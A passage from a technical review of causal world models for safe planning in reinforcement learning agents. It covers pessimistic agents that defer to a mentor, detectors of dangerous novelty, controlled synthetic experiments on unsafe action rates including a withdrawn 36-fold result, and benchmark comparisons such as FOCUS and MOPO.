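| Fixed variables and arrows | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Revises variables and arrows | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knows all variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

"Best" and "worst" are the problems where the revising agent did best and worst. Its advantage in total reward collected during learning was much smaller, under 1% on its best problem.

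The result shows that a wrong fixed graph can lead to poor decisions and that an agent can repair one, but under favorable conditions. The expert knows the whole problem and always tells the truth. The agent can observe a new variable as soon as it hears of it, so the vehicle would already need a sensor that detects ice. Each problem involves only one decision. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, with about a million possible states.

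An agent without an expert has to discover new possibilities by itself. In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014), the agent can choose an "explore" action that might reveal actions it did not know about. That may be reasonable for a robot learning new movements, but it is a dangerous way to learn about ice while driving at 72 km/h.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed FOCUS, study an agent that comes across states it did not know existed in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. Their agent has no causal graph. It estimates the value of every known state, and when it enters a new one, its first estimate is the average of the known values. It also chooses the action that looks best on average across the states it knows.

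They prove an upper bound on the agent's total regret over all its episodes. With S states, A actions, T episodes and H steps per episode, the bound is of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

leaving out constants and logarithms. The last term is the extra cost of not knowing all the states at the start. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

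This is reassuring about learning but not about safety. The proof assumes that unknown states are, with high probability, worth no more than the average known state, so using that average as their starting value is deliberately optimistic. An agent new to ice would begin by treating it like an average road. The proof also assumes that any action in any state can lead to every other state, which rules out a crash that the agent cannot undo. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, each of these transitions must have a probability of at least 0.4%, so there can be at most 244 states. The agent must also be able to recognise a state as new, which it could not do if its sensors gave the same readings on ice as on a dry road.

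### Pessimism and deferral without a causal graph

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with the opposite attitude to the unfamiliar. The agent considers a very large set of world models and updates the probability of each as it learns. It keeps the most probable models, enough that their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result among them.

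Suppose the agent can take a main road worth 0.5 or a shortcut. The shortcut is worth 0.9 under a model with 90% probability, 0.6 under one with 8%, and 0 under one with 2%. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models. The shortcut is worth at least 0.6 under both, so the agent takes it. With β = 0.99, the agent considers all three models and stays on the main road because the shortcut could be worth 0.

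Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it deferring falls to zero.

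Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let μ be the true world. For any such event E, the agent's set also contains a doomsday version of μ, which is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. No data can distinguish the two while E has not happened. As long as the agent keeps the doomsday version among the models it considers, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, so it chooses something else or defers. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

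1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the initial probability of the true world and c is the initial probability of the doomsday version divided by w. If both w and c are 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise w. At w = 0.5, β = 0.99995 is enough.

The designer does not have to name the event or know that it is bad, so this is a much more direct answer to unknown unknowns than a causal graph. The theorem would cover the first attempt to drive on a white, frozen surface even if nobody had mentioned ice, provided the camera could see the surface. It cannot cover ice that does not affect what the agent observes, because E must depend on the agent's observations, rewards and actions.

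This guarantee holds only if the true world is in the agent's set. Cohen and Hutter can make this condition barely restrictive by including every world that a computer could simulate, but then the calculations are intractable. The theorem also does not rule out the mentor causing the event, and an agent driving a vehicle that is already sliding has little time to ask the mentor for help.

A causal mask would shrink the set of models and simplify the calculations, but it conflicts with the proof, which requires the set to include doomsday models, many of them absurd as causal theories. In one, switching on the wipers on a dry day for the first time ruins everything forever. A graph with no arrow from the wipers to anything that matters excludes that model, so a masked agent would use the wipers without hesitation. This avoids needless caution if the graph is correct, but if an arrow is missing,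 the mask removes the hypothesis that would have protected the agent. A designer could perhaps use the masked model for ordinary planning and a broader set of models to decide when to defer.

### Harmless and dangerous novelty

Any agent that becomes cautious when its predictions fail has to tell which failures matter. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested how well standard methods do this. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 attempts. They then changed the task in five ways the arm had never encountered and counted the attempts in which it dropped the box on the floor, or on the table from more than 10 cm.

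They tried three detectors, each set to accept 99% of ordinary data. One compared each state with the states seen in training, and another predicted several steps ahead from the recent sequence. The third is closest to the argument about causal models, because it used a learned model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and raised an alarm when the prediction was wrong. An alarm counted as timely only if freezing the arm at that moment could still have prevented the drop. The table gives the results for the third detector.

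| Change | Attempts with a drop, out of 100 | Drops that freezing could prevent | Timely alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

On average, the three detectors gave timely alarms for 52% to 65% of the drops and false alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases without a drop. Yet all three averaged about 0.9 on a common measure of how well a detector separates changed conditions from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were quite good at detecting change but poor at indicating whether it was dangerous.

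The heavy box is the closest match to ice, because the arm's observations did not include weight and the difference appeared only on contact. The prediction-based detector did better there than the other two, which gave timely alarms for only 10% and 13% of the drops. This supports the idea that prediction errors help reveal hidden physical changes, though the detector still missed more than half of the drops.

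None of these detectors used a causal graph, so the experiment does not show whether one would help. A graph might reduce false alarms by letting the agent ignore errors in mechanisms that have no path to anything dangerous. For example, the agent could ignore an error in a box's predicted colour, but not in its predicted motion. However, the graph may be incomplete. If the red boxes were the heavy ones, colour might be linked to danger, and an agent whose graph lacked that link would ignore the warning.

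Even a perfect detector would have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops with the moving box, because freezing the arm did not help in the others. Deferring is safe only if the agent can do something safe in the meantime. A vehicle that detects ice as it approaches can slow down gently, but if it detects the ice only after failing to stop, it may have no safe action left.

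## Controlled experiments on safety in synthetic worlds

To test whether a causal restriction prevents harmful actions, an experimenter has to know what every available action would have caused, including the ones the agent rejected. Because this is rarely possible outside a simulation, Madapathi built small artificial worlds with known causal graphs and ran the same planner with several different world models, so that any difference in unsafe choices comes from the world model. The motivating example is a program that changes a company's database as requested but also removes a rule that other services depend on. The harm appears a step or two after the action, so the agent has to predict indirect effects to avoid it.

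### The worlds and the task

Each world has 10 or 20 numerical variables. At every step, each variable takes a new value:

next value = tanh(weighted sum of its causes) + noise

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent's readings contain a further error of the same size. Madapathi drew the arrows at random. The five 10-variable graphs have between 8 and 15 arrows, and the two 20-variable graphs have 56 and 66.

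An action sets a variable to a chosen value at the next step. The training log covers 10,000 steps, and in about half of them the program set one randomly chosen variable to a random value between −1.5 and 1.5. These random actions remove many of the coincidences that made the rainy log misleading. No hidden variable influences both the actions and their outcomes, so an unrestricted model has a fair chance of learning the right effects.

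In each world, an action is unsafe if the safety variable reaches a threshold within three steps. The safety variable is always the one with the most direct and indirect causes, which makes indirect effects important. The goal variable is the one with the second most causes. Random actions push either variable past its threshold about 30% of the time.

Suppose an action sets variable A to 1, A influences B with a weight of 0.8, and B influences the safety variable with a weight of 1. If everything else is zero and there is no noise, A is 1 after one step, B is tanh(0.8) = 0.66 after two, and the safety variable is tanh(0.66) = 0.58 after three. This action is unsafe in the world with the lowest threshold, 0.39. If the model lacked either arrow, it would predict no effect on the safety variable, and the agent would accept the action.

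Each test has 300 episodes with six candidate actions each. The planner picks the most promising candidate among those it predicts will stay safe for three steps. In a quarter of the episodes, no candidate is safe and the planner should defer. Each of the remaining episodes has at least one safe candidate that reaches the goal, so the highest possible goal rate is 75%.

In one version of the task, every candidate sets a single variable, as in the log. In the other, every candidate sets two variables at once, which never happens in the log. The second version tests the claim that a planner can predict new combinations of actions by combining mechanisms it learned separately.

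### Measuring safety between two reference planners

The worlds differ in difficulty, so Madapathi compares each model with two reference planners. The oracle simulates the true world, but it starts from the noisy readings and cannot predict future noise, so it still chooses an unsafe action in 3.7% to 16% of episodes. The no-model planner assumes that actions change nothing, and its rate is between 27% and 39%. If v is the rate for the model under test, its normalised excess violation rate is

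(v − v for the oracle) / (v for the no-model planner − v for the oracle)

A score of 0 means the agent chooses unsafe actions as often as the oracle, and a score of 1 means it does so as often as the no-model planner, which ignores what its actions do. In a world where the oracle chooses an unsafe action in 10% of episodes and the no-model planner in 30%, a score of 0.25 means a raw rate of 10% + 0.25 × 20% = 15%, or 45 unsafe choices in 300 episodes. A score of 0.31 means 16.2%, or about 49.

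### The models

Madapathi calls the causally restricted model an Action-Conditioned Latent Structural Causal Model, or AC-LSCM. It has one small neural network per variable and a learned mask that selects each network's inputs. When an action sets a variable, the model inserts the chosen value, and the effect spreads along the causal graph's arrows starting at the next step. The factored version uses the variables the agent observes, while the latent version first uses another network to convert the observations into latent factors.

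The three unrestricted models are small versions of common designs. The "Vanilla VAE" compresses the readings into latent factors and predicts all of them with a single network. The "Dreamer-style" model, named after a family of world models, does the same with a recurrent network. The third is a transformer that predicts the readings directly.

All three models treat the action as another input, so they have to learn from data that setting a variable to 1 makes it 1. This could put them at a disadvantage unrelated to the causal graph. Madapathi therefore also tested them with a "do-wrapper", which has the model predict what would happen without an action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues the simulation from there. A designer can add the wrapper to any model by specifying which variables each action sets.

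### Results with observed variables

The table gives the normalised excess violation rates, where lower is safer.

| World model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored AC-LSCM | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Vanilla VAE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Vanilla VAE with do-wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
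| Dreamer-style | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Dreamer-style with do-wrapper | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Transformer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Transformer with do-wrapper | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The factored AC-LSCM has the best score in every column, but some margins are more reliable than others. Madapathi trained each model three times per world and compared runs that used the same training data. For familiar actions in the 10-variable worlds, the factored model was safer than the VAE with the do-wrapper in only 8 of 15 pairs, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise. The raw rates, averaged over the five worlds, are 14.0% and 15.1%.

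The evidence is stronger for actions that set two variables. The factored model scored 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the best unrestricted model, and was safer in 13 of 15 pairs. The restriction therefore helped most with these actions, as expected from the argument about combining mechanisms.

In the 20-variable worlds, the difference between 0.41 and 0.53 for familiar actions comes almost entirely from the second world. There, the factored model chose an unsafe action in 21.3% of episodes and the Dreamer-style model with the do-wrapper in 23.8%, compared with 14.9% and 15.1% in the first world. The two reference planners are only 11.3 percentage points apart in the second world, so normalising turns the 2.5-point gap into 0.22. The factored model was safer in four of the six pairs, with an average advantage of 0.11 and a standard error of 0.12. With two-variable actions, it was safer than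 each model with the do-wrapper in at least five of the six pairs.

In the 10-variable worlds, the factored model reached the goal in 73% of episodes, close to the maximum of 75% and slightly more often than any of the unrestricted models. More frequent deferring therefore does not explain how it avoided unsafe actions.

After three simulated steps, the restricted model also had lower prediction error than the matching unrestricted model in all 396 paired comparisons. Even with this many comparisons, the result is limited evidence about safety, because an error changes the planner's choice only when it moves a prediction across a threshold or changes which safe action looks best.

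### What the mask adds

Unlike the unrestricted models, the factored model has a separate mechanism for each variable, treats actions as interventions, and works on the readings themselves. Its overall advantage therefore does not measure the effect of the causal restriction. The do-wrapper isolates the effect of treating actions as interventions. With two-variable actions in the 10-variable worlds, it improved the VAE's score from 0.40 to 0.28, about half of the way to the factored model's 0.18.

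A better test of the mask is to train the same factored model without the sparsity penalty. This model still has separate mechanisms and handles actions correctly, but it keeps every arrow, so any variable can influence any prediction.

| Factored AC-LSCM | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
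| Learned mask | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| True graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

With 10 variables, the model without the mask scores almost the same as the VAE with the do-wrapper, so most of the remaining advantage comes from the mask. That advantage is small for familiar actions and larger for new combinations. Madapathi's paired comparisons cover only the three unrestricted designs, so it is less clear how much of the difference between the first two rows is noise.

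The learned mask was almost as good as the true graph. It matched the true graph exactly in all 15 runs with 10 variables. With 20 variables, it missed two to four of the real arrows but added no false ones. Madapathi attributes the gap between 0.41 and 0.34 to these missing arrows.

Madapathi repeated the test with shorter logs on three of the 10-variable graphs, and the results show when a mask is worth having. The scores below are for two-variable actions.

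| Steps in the log | No mask | Learned mask | True graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Restricting the model to the true graph improved the score by 0.10 with 500 steps and by 0.05 with 10,000. With 500 steps, training removed no arrows, so the learned mask had no effect. The causal restriction was therefore most useful when the agent had too little data to learn the graph, so a designer would have had to supply it. With 2,000 steps, the model recovered the graph exactly and got most of the benefit.

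How the model carries out an intervention made little difference. In one variant, the mechanism of the variable being set receives the chosen value as an input and has to learn to output it. With 10 variables, this changed the score only from 0.25 to 0.26. Whether the intervention reaches the right variable matters much more, as the latent model's results show.

### When the factors are latent

With latent factors, AC-LSCM was the least safe model at both graph sizes. Its scores for one-variable actions were 0.68 with 10 variables and 0.90 with 20, so in the larger worlds it was hardly safer than a planner that ignores its actions.

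The model applies an action on the third observed variable to the third latent factor, but nothing in training makes the two correspond. The third factor might mix several variables. The model can still predict one step well, because the network that converts factors back into readings can compensate for actions like those in the log. Over several steps, the effects of the intervention spread from the wrong factor through a graph of the wrong variables. The do-wrapper acts on the readings instead, and it improved the score with 10 variables from 0.68 to 0.34.

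The mask contributed to the failure. When Madapathi removed the sparsity penalty from the latent model, its score also improved, from 0.68 to 0.35 (lower is better). On the three graphs with shorter logs, increasing the data from 500 to 10,000 steps worsened the masked version's score for one-variable actions from 0.41 to 0.59, but improved the unmasked version's score from 0.39 to 0.15. The penalty found the true graph among observed variables, but it removed connections that the latent model needed.

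### Counterfactual data and a dense model that did better

Some versions also trained on counterfactual pairs, which record what happened after one action and what would have happened after another with the same noise. Suppose a model predicts a speed of 50 without braking and 40 with braking, and the actual speed without braking was 47. The model attributes the −3 difference to noise, such as a headwind, and predicts that braking would have given 37. Training then compares 37 with the speed in the counterfactual record. A simulator can produce such records by replaying a moment, but a log of real driving contains only what happened.

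Madapathi also gave these pairs to the unrestricted models so that AC-LSCM would not have a data advantage, but the pairs did not help those models much. With 10 variables and one-variable actions, the VAE's score stayed at 0.33, the transformer's improved from 0.45 to 0.43, and the Dreamer-style model's worsened from 0.49 to 0.57. The factored AC-LSCM did not improve with 10 variables, but with 20 its score improved from 0.41 to 0.33. Madapathi suggests that a model needs a step for recovering the noise to make good use of the pairs, which the unrestricted models lack.

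The latent AC-LSCM without a mask benefited most from the extra data. Its score fell from 0.35 to 0.20, the lowest of any model for one-variable actions with 10 variables. This counts against the claim that the causal restriction produces the safest planner, because a model in which every factor could influence every other did better than a masked model with exactly the right graph. The extra data did not improve the masked model's score. For two-variable actions the scores were close, at 0.20 for the latent model without a mask and 0.18 for the factored model without the extra data.

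The dense model may be less dependable than the factored model. Without counterfactual data, it scored 0.15 on the three graphs used for the shorter logs, slightly better than the factored model's 0.16. Its average over all five graphs was 0.35, which implies about 0.65 on the other two, where the factored model averaged 0.37. Madapathi did not test the dense latent model with counterfactual data on 20 variables, where the mask could matter more.

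### The withdrawn 36-fold claim

An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger effect. Its restricted model chose an unsafe action in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18.0% for a transformer, a 36-fold difference. Madapathi reran the experiment, found two serious problems, and withdrew the claim.

The first problem was that the model had learned an empty graph. Madapathi measured the distance between the learned graph and the true one by counting wrong arrows, and took a distance of 8 as a sign of accurate learning. But the true graph had 8 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would also have a distance of 8. The distance equalled the number of true arrows in every run on every type of graph.

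Several features of the training had removed the arrows. Each arrow started exactly at the threshold for being kept, and two penalties pushed it down. One penalty was meant to prevent cycles, which cannot form because every arrow runs from one step to the next. Each arrow's mask value could also lie between 0 and 1 during training. If the value fell to 0.1, the arrow's mechanism could multiply the input by ten and predict as well as before, so the penalties could shrink the values with little loss of accuracy. At the end of training, the program rounded all the small values to zero. The corrected version starts every arrow well above the threshold and uses only mask values of 0 and 1 during training.

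The second problem was that every candidate action in the task set the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model with an empty graph could do well by predicting that setting a variable to 2 makes it about 2. The unsafe values were between 1.6 and 2.5, while the values in the training log never exceeded 1.5, so the test measured whether a model could extrapolate to larger numbers, which the transformer did badly. When Madapathi moved the thresholds so that all the values were within the training range, the transformer's rate of unsafe choices fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The VAE and the Dreamer-style model made no unsafe choices on either version once the planner checked safety using their predicted readings instead of their latent factors.

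A model with no causal knowledge can therefore produce a very low violation rate. The corrected experiment guards against this by making safety depend on indirect effects, keeping all action values within the training range, and including a planner that ignores its actions.

### Limits of the experiment

A single author produced the corrected results, using seven graphs, only two of which have 20 variables. Madapathi released the code and the results of every run, so others can check them. The unrestricted models used the same settings as in the first version, and tuning might improve their results.

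The worlds also suit the restricted model unusually well. Each variable has a separate mechanism with added noise, and every effect takes one step. The agent knows which variables its actions set and observes every variable, though with some error. Madapathi calls this the most favourable setting for the factored model and has not tested camera images, hidden variables or language-model agents.

The only new thing in the test is the combination of two familiar kinds of action. The episodes start from ordinary states and the mechanisms never change, so the test does not cover cases like the worn brakes or the ice. Nobody interferes with the readings or chooses actions to mislead the model, so the experiment does not measure resistance to an attacker.

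Even with the true graph, the planner scored 0.24 and 0.34, compared with the oracle's 0. Madapathi attributes the remaining errors, which cannot come from wrong arrows, to mechanisms learned from noisy data and simulations that start from noisy readings. A planner that estimated uncertainty and kept a safety margin might avoid more of these errors, and using it might also change how the models rank.

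The score counts every violation equally, however far the safety variable exceeds its threshold. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a planner can meet an average safety limit and still allow a few severe violations. It also recommends evaluating the world model and the planner separately, since a planner can fail even when the model's predictions are accurate. Madapathi's design separates the two fairly well by keeping the planner fixed and measuring prediction error as well as violations.

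### Crashes and failed missions

In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) count crashes in a more realistic simulation, where a group of cars learns to merge from a slip road into traffic. Their method infers a graph of which cars influence which others. To decide whether to include an arrow from car A to car B, it predicts B's next action given what A did and compares this with the average prediction over everything A could have done. It includes the arrow only if the difference is large and reasonably certain.

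In heavy traffic, the crash rate was 56.23% lower than the best competing method's, and the rate of successful merges was 66.04% higher than the best competing rate. The method also corrects policies that it predicts to be too risky, so these figures do not show how much the graph contributed. The graph helps to assign credit and responsibility to individual cars during training, and the cars then drive without it. It does not restrict a world model that the cars use for planning.

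*Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) compares PETS, an unrestricted group of neural networks, with a robot model that is a closer match to the causal restriction. The robot model estimates a probability for each arrow and draws a new mask for every prediction. No probability can fall below 2%, which resembles the compromise of treating omitted connections as improbable instead of impossible. Using one fixed graph instead reduced performance by 3.2% on a pole-balancing task and by 5.8% on a task where a robot arm pushes an object.

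A simulated ground vehicle attempted two missions while noise corrupted its estimate of its own position. It completed the first in 85.7% of attempts with the masked model and 55.7% with PETS. On the second, up a steep slope where it could slip, the rates were 27% and 2.8%. A mission can fail without being dangerous, so these figures are only weak evidence about safety.

The masked model's advantage does not come mainly from resistance to noise. In a further test with several planner settings, it completed the first mission every time when there was no noise, while PETS completed it only 45% of the time. On the slope, PETS did slightly better than the masked model at two of the higher noise levels. The masked model was also far smaller and needed less than a two-hundredth of the computation per prediction for this vehicle. This difference in size may have affected the results.

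Another test by Murillo-González and colleagues bears on the argument that a change should disrupt few mechanisms. Partway through a run, they changed how strongly the vehicle responded to its commands, without signaling the change to the model. Turning speed affects only the vehicle's heading, while forward speed affects both coordinates of its position. The masked model's prediction error rose by 0.010 when they changed the response to turning commands and by 0.016 when they changed the response to forward commands. The other models had larger errors after the changes. These results support the argument as it applies to prediction, but the test did not examine whether the vehicle then acted more cautiously.

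### Knowing when not to use the model

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *CausalNav*, built a controller that uses its causal model only if the model predicted accurately enough during a fixed calibration period early in training. Otherwise the controller uses an ordinary learned policy. They tested it on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, and changed the masses and lengths after training. They measured reward but did not measure safety violations.

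On the pole task, the learned graph was moderately accurate, with an F1 score of 0.59. Across ten training runs, its accuracy had no clear relation to how much reward the controller gained (correlation −0.15). This is weak evidence that a better graph does not improve control, because the causal model's advice can reinforce the action the ordinary policy already prefers but cannot change it. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute any difference in reward to another component, a group of three policy networks.

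On the pendulum task, the controller did not use the causal model in any of the ten runs. This was the right choice, because relying more heavily on the planner in earlier trials had lowered the reward by 34 to 54 points, on a task where totals were typically around −1,250. The result illustrates the kind of caution that Madapathi's planner lacks. It is weaker evidence that an agent can recognise a bad model, because the controller also switches the causal model off for every task with more than two actions. Zhang and colleagues chose that rule after seeing both tasks, and they acknowledge that it may not apply to others.

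### Worlds with a hidden common cause

Madapathi's worlds contain no hidden variable like the players' health in the ball game, which influenced both who shot and who scored. Song and Cai (2026) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that such a variable causes a prediction error that no amount of ordinary logged data can remove. Suppose each unit of a hidden factor changes an outcome by 0.5. In the log, the factor was on average 2 units higher when a certain action occurred than it is when the agent chooses that action itself. The best predictor trained on the log will be wrong by 1 on average. If the outcome affects a later variable with a weight of 0.8, the prediction for that variable will be wrong by 0.8.

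A mask cannot correct this error. Song and Cai instead use records of how one part of a system responds when the agent acts on another. They prove that a causal model can predict better than an observational one if it has enough of these records and its mechanisms are accurate. In their experiments with agents based on language models, the clearest gains came in tasks where the agent calls software tools whose effects depend on one another.

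*CAR-DESPOT* (Cannizzaro and Kunze, 2023) directly tested planning with a hidden common cause. A simulated robot crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding occupied cells, and in one cell an electromagnet interferes with its sensors. The interference affects both which action the robot reflexively chooses and where it ends up. A planner that treated its actions as interventions found better policies than the standard planner it was based on. But its designers supplied the causal graph, and it learned the probabilities from data in which the interference was visible. Cannizzaro and Kunze justify this by supposing that people with extra sensors survey the site before the robot works there alone.

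## Evidence from reinforcement learning benchmarks

Researchers usually compare reinforcement learning agents on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with standard scoring. The score is nearly always the return, the total reward an agent collects in an episode. For causal world models, benchmark returns are much more common than counts of unsafe choices like Madapathi's. They are only indirect evidence about safety, because a return reflects a harm only if the reward function penalises it.

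### Adding a mask to an offline algorithm

Zhu and colleagues tested their theory in 2022 by adding a mask to MOPO, an existing offline algorithm. MOPO learns an unrestricted model from logged data and trains a policy inside it. It lowers the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain, which discourages the policy from moving far from the logged data. Their algorithm, FOCUS, works the same way, except that it first learns a causal graph from the data and uses the mask to restrict the model to that graph.

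The independence test in FOCUS works for continuous variables and doesn't assume that effects are linear. It returns a p-value for each possible arrow, and a low one counts as evidence that the arrow is real.

The result depends on which other variables the test holds fixed. FOCUS holds every other variable fixed at the current step and none at the next step. This controls for common causes at the current step, such as the rain in the wiper example, and avoids the false connections that holding next-step variables fixed could create. Suppose an alarm sounds when the car is going too fast or the seat belt is undone. The belt has no effect on speed, but if the alarm is sounding and the belt is fastened, the car must be speeding. A test that held the alarm fixed would therefore find a link between belt and speed.

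Under this rule, if one variable changes a second, which changes a third within the same time step, FOCUS also draws an arrow from the first to the third. Zhu and colleagues accept this extra arrow because the first variable influences the third, though indirectly.

FOCUS applies one threshold to all pairs. To choose it, FOCUS sorts the p-values and looks for a gap between the low ones, which should belong to real arrows, and the rest. High p-values can be far apart by chance, so FOCUS divides each p-value by its position in the list before comparing neighbours.

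This procedure classified 99.3% of the possible arrows correctly. Accuracy fell to 65% when the test also held the next-step variables fixed, and to 62% with a test that assumes linear effects. LNCM, a method designed for agents that can experiment, reached 52% with ten times as many samples, because it gave almost every arrow a probability of about one half.

FOCUS then copies MOPO's network once for each next-step variable and masks the inputs of each copy. Its model therefore differs from MOPO's in both the separate networks and the masks, so comparing the two models does not show how much each change contributes.

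Zhu and colleagues used two tasks, steering a toy car to a destination and balancing a pole (the "inverted pendulum"). They prepared three logs for each task. The first records a random policy, the "medium" log records a single half-trained policy, and the "replay" log records everything that half-trained policy did during training. The table gives the returns.

| Task and log | FOCUS | MOPO | LNCM |
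|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car, random | 68.1 ± 20.9 | −30.3 ± 49.9 | 9.9 ± 42.5 |
| Toy car, medium | −58.9 ± 41.3 | −50.1 ± 34.2 | −5.4 ± 32.5 |
| Toy car, replay | 86.2 ± 18.2 | 46.2 ± 28.1 | 11.4 ± 24.0 |
| Pendulum, random | 23.5 ± 17.9 | 8.5 ± 6.2 | 13.3 ± 0.9 |
| Pendulum, medium | 24.9 ± 14.1 | 2.5 ± 0.08 | 3.1 ± 0.7 |
| Pendulum, replay | 49.2 ± 19.0 | 43.4 ± 7.7 | 16.3 ± 6.4 |

FOCUS did better than MOPO on five of the six logs, with the largest gains on the car's random log and the pendulum's medium log. The gain on the pendulum's replay log was well within the noise. Replay logs are the most varied, so they contain fewer coincidences for an unrestricted model to learn. This fits the theorems, in which the benefit of a mask depends on how strong the spurious correlations are. When Zhu and colleagues mixed medium and replay data, FOCUS also needed a smaller share of replay data than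 MOPO to do well.

Every method failed on the toy car's medium log, where the data lie along one fixed route from the start to the destination. Zhu and colleagues count even LNCM's −5.4 as a failure and conclude that a causal model can also fail when the data are extremely biased. Masking irrelevant inputs does not give the model any data about what happens away from the route. For an agent that may meet unfamiliar conditions, this failure matters at least as much as the five gains.

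The experiments measured returns and the accuracy of the graph. They did not measure crashes or any other safety cost.

### How sparse robot tasks are

The pendulum is the only MuJoCo task in these results because Zhu and colleagues expected the others to have almost fully connected graphs. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked how sparse such tasks are. They recorded a million steps of a trained agent in each of eight simulated robot tasks. At every step, they calculated how much a very small change in each current variable would affect each variable at the next step. If the true graph has no arrow from the current variable to the next one, this effect is always zero.

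| Task | Possible arrows between state variables | Arrows that were never active |
|---|---|---|
| ReacherHard | 16 | 3 (18.75%) |
| SwimmerSwimmer6 | 256 | 30 (11.72%) |
| CheetahRun | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |
| WalkerRun | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |
| Each of the other four | 16 to 64 | 0 |

Every action input affected every state variable at some point, so a correct fixed mask would remove very little in these tasks. The true graphs may be even denser, since some arrows might become active only in states the trained agents never reached. Four tasks had no missing arrows, and one of them was balancing a pole on a cart. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the pendulum's graph stays sparse, although the two studies used different versions of the simulator.

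The study counted an influence as zero only if it was below 10⁻¹⁵, so even a negligible effect counted as an arrow. The results show that exact sparsity is rare, but not how much accuracy a model would lose if a mask removed only the weakest connections.

Many arrows were active only some of the time. In one task, a robot finger spins an object, and more variables influence one another while the finger is touching it than while it spins freely. In another, a ball hangs from a cup by a string, and connections appear when the string becomes taut. Pandaram and colleagues conclude that sparsity is real but depends on the state, and warn that assuming too much sparsity could block important interactions.

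Physical harm often involves contact, and a robot arm has no effect on a person's position until it touches them. If the logged data contains no such contact, a method that infers one fixed graph may omit the arrow from the arm to the person. The planner will then predict that swinging the arm has no effect on anyone.

When Pandaram and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to predict the next state, its predictions depended on far more inputs than the true dynamics did. A general penalty on these dependencies made the predictions less accurate. Penalising only the dependencies that are absent from the true dynamics did not reduce accuracy, but it did not significantly improve it either. This narrower penalty also requires knowing the structure in advance.

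These findings may help explain the results of Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*. They tested agents on eight robot-control tasks from the same family, first normally and then with random delays, so that the agent saw the environment as it was one to five steps earlier. One of the agents, CWM, comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) and has an explicit causal graph, which it infers with independence tests. CWM had the lowest returns overall without delays, and its returns stayed low on most tasks with delays.

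Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unstable causal discovery and accumulating model errors. A sparse graph would also leave out real causes if the true graphs are nearly fully connected. The original CWM paper, which was about explaining agents' decisions, also compared its model with dense ones to show how much worse a sparse graph performs. The evidence against explicit graphs is limited, since Zhao and colleagues tested only one such method and were promoting a rival method.

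That rival, CausalDreamer, had the best returns on most tasks, with and without delays. The model divides the robot's readings into groups and learns how strongly each group should influence its estimate of the others. It never removes a connection, and it predicts the next state through a single summary of all the groups, so its "implicit causal graph" is not a causal restriction. Cutting the list of readings into equal chunks, without regard to their meaning, worked almost as well as grouping them by physical quantity, which makes it doubtful that the gains come from finding the right causal variables. Average return was the only measure of performance, so the study does not show whether the agents behaved more safely under delay.

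### Accurate graphs and good control

Most benchmarks have one fixed causal structure, which makes it hard to tell when causal models help. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces two environments in which the experimenter can vary this structure. In the physics environment, an agent pushes blocks around a five-by-five grid, and a heavy block can push a lighter one but not the reverse. In the chemistry environment, the agent changes the colour of a block, which may change the colours of others according to a graph that the experimenter chooses. The graph can be a long chain, for example, or one in which no effect travels further than one block. The world models receive only images and must infer the variables from them.

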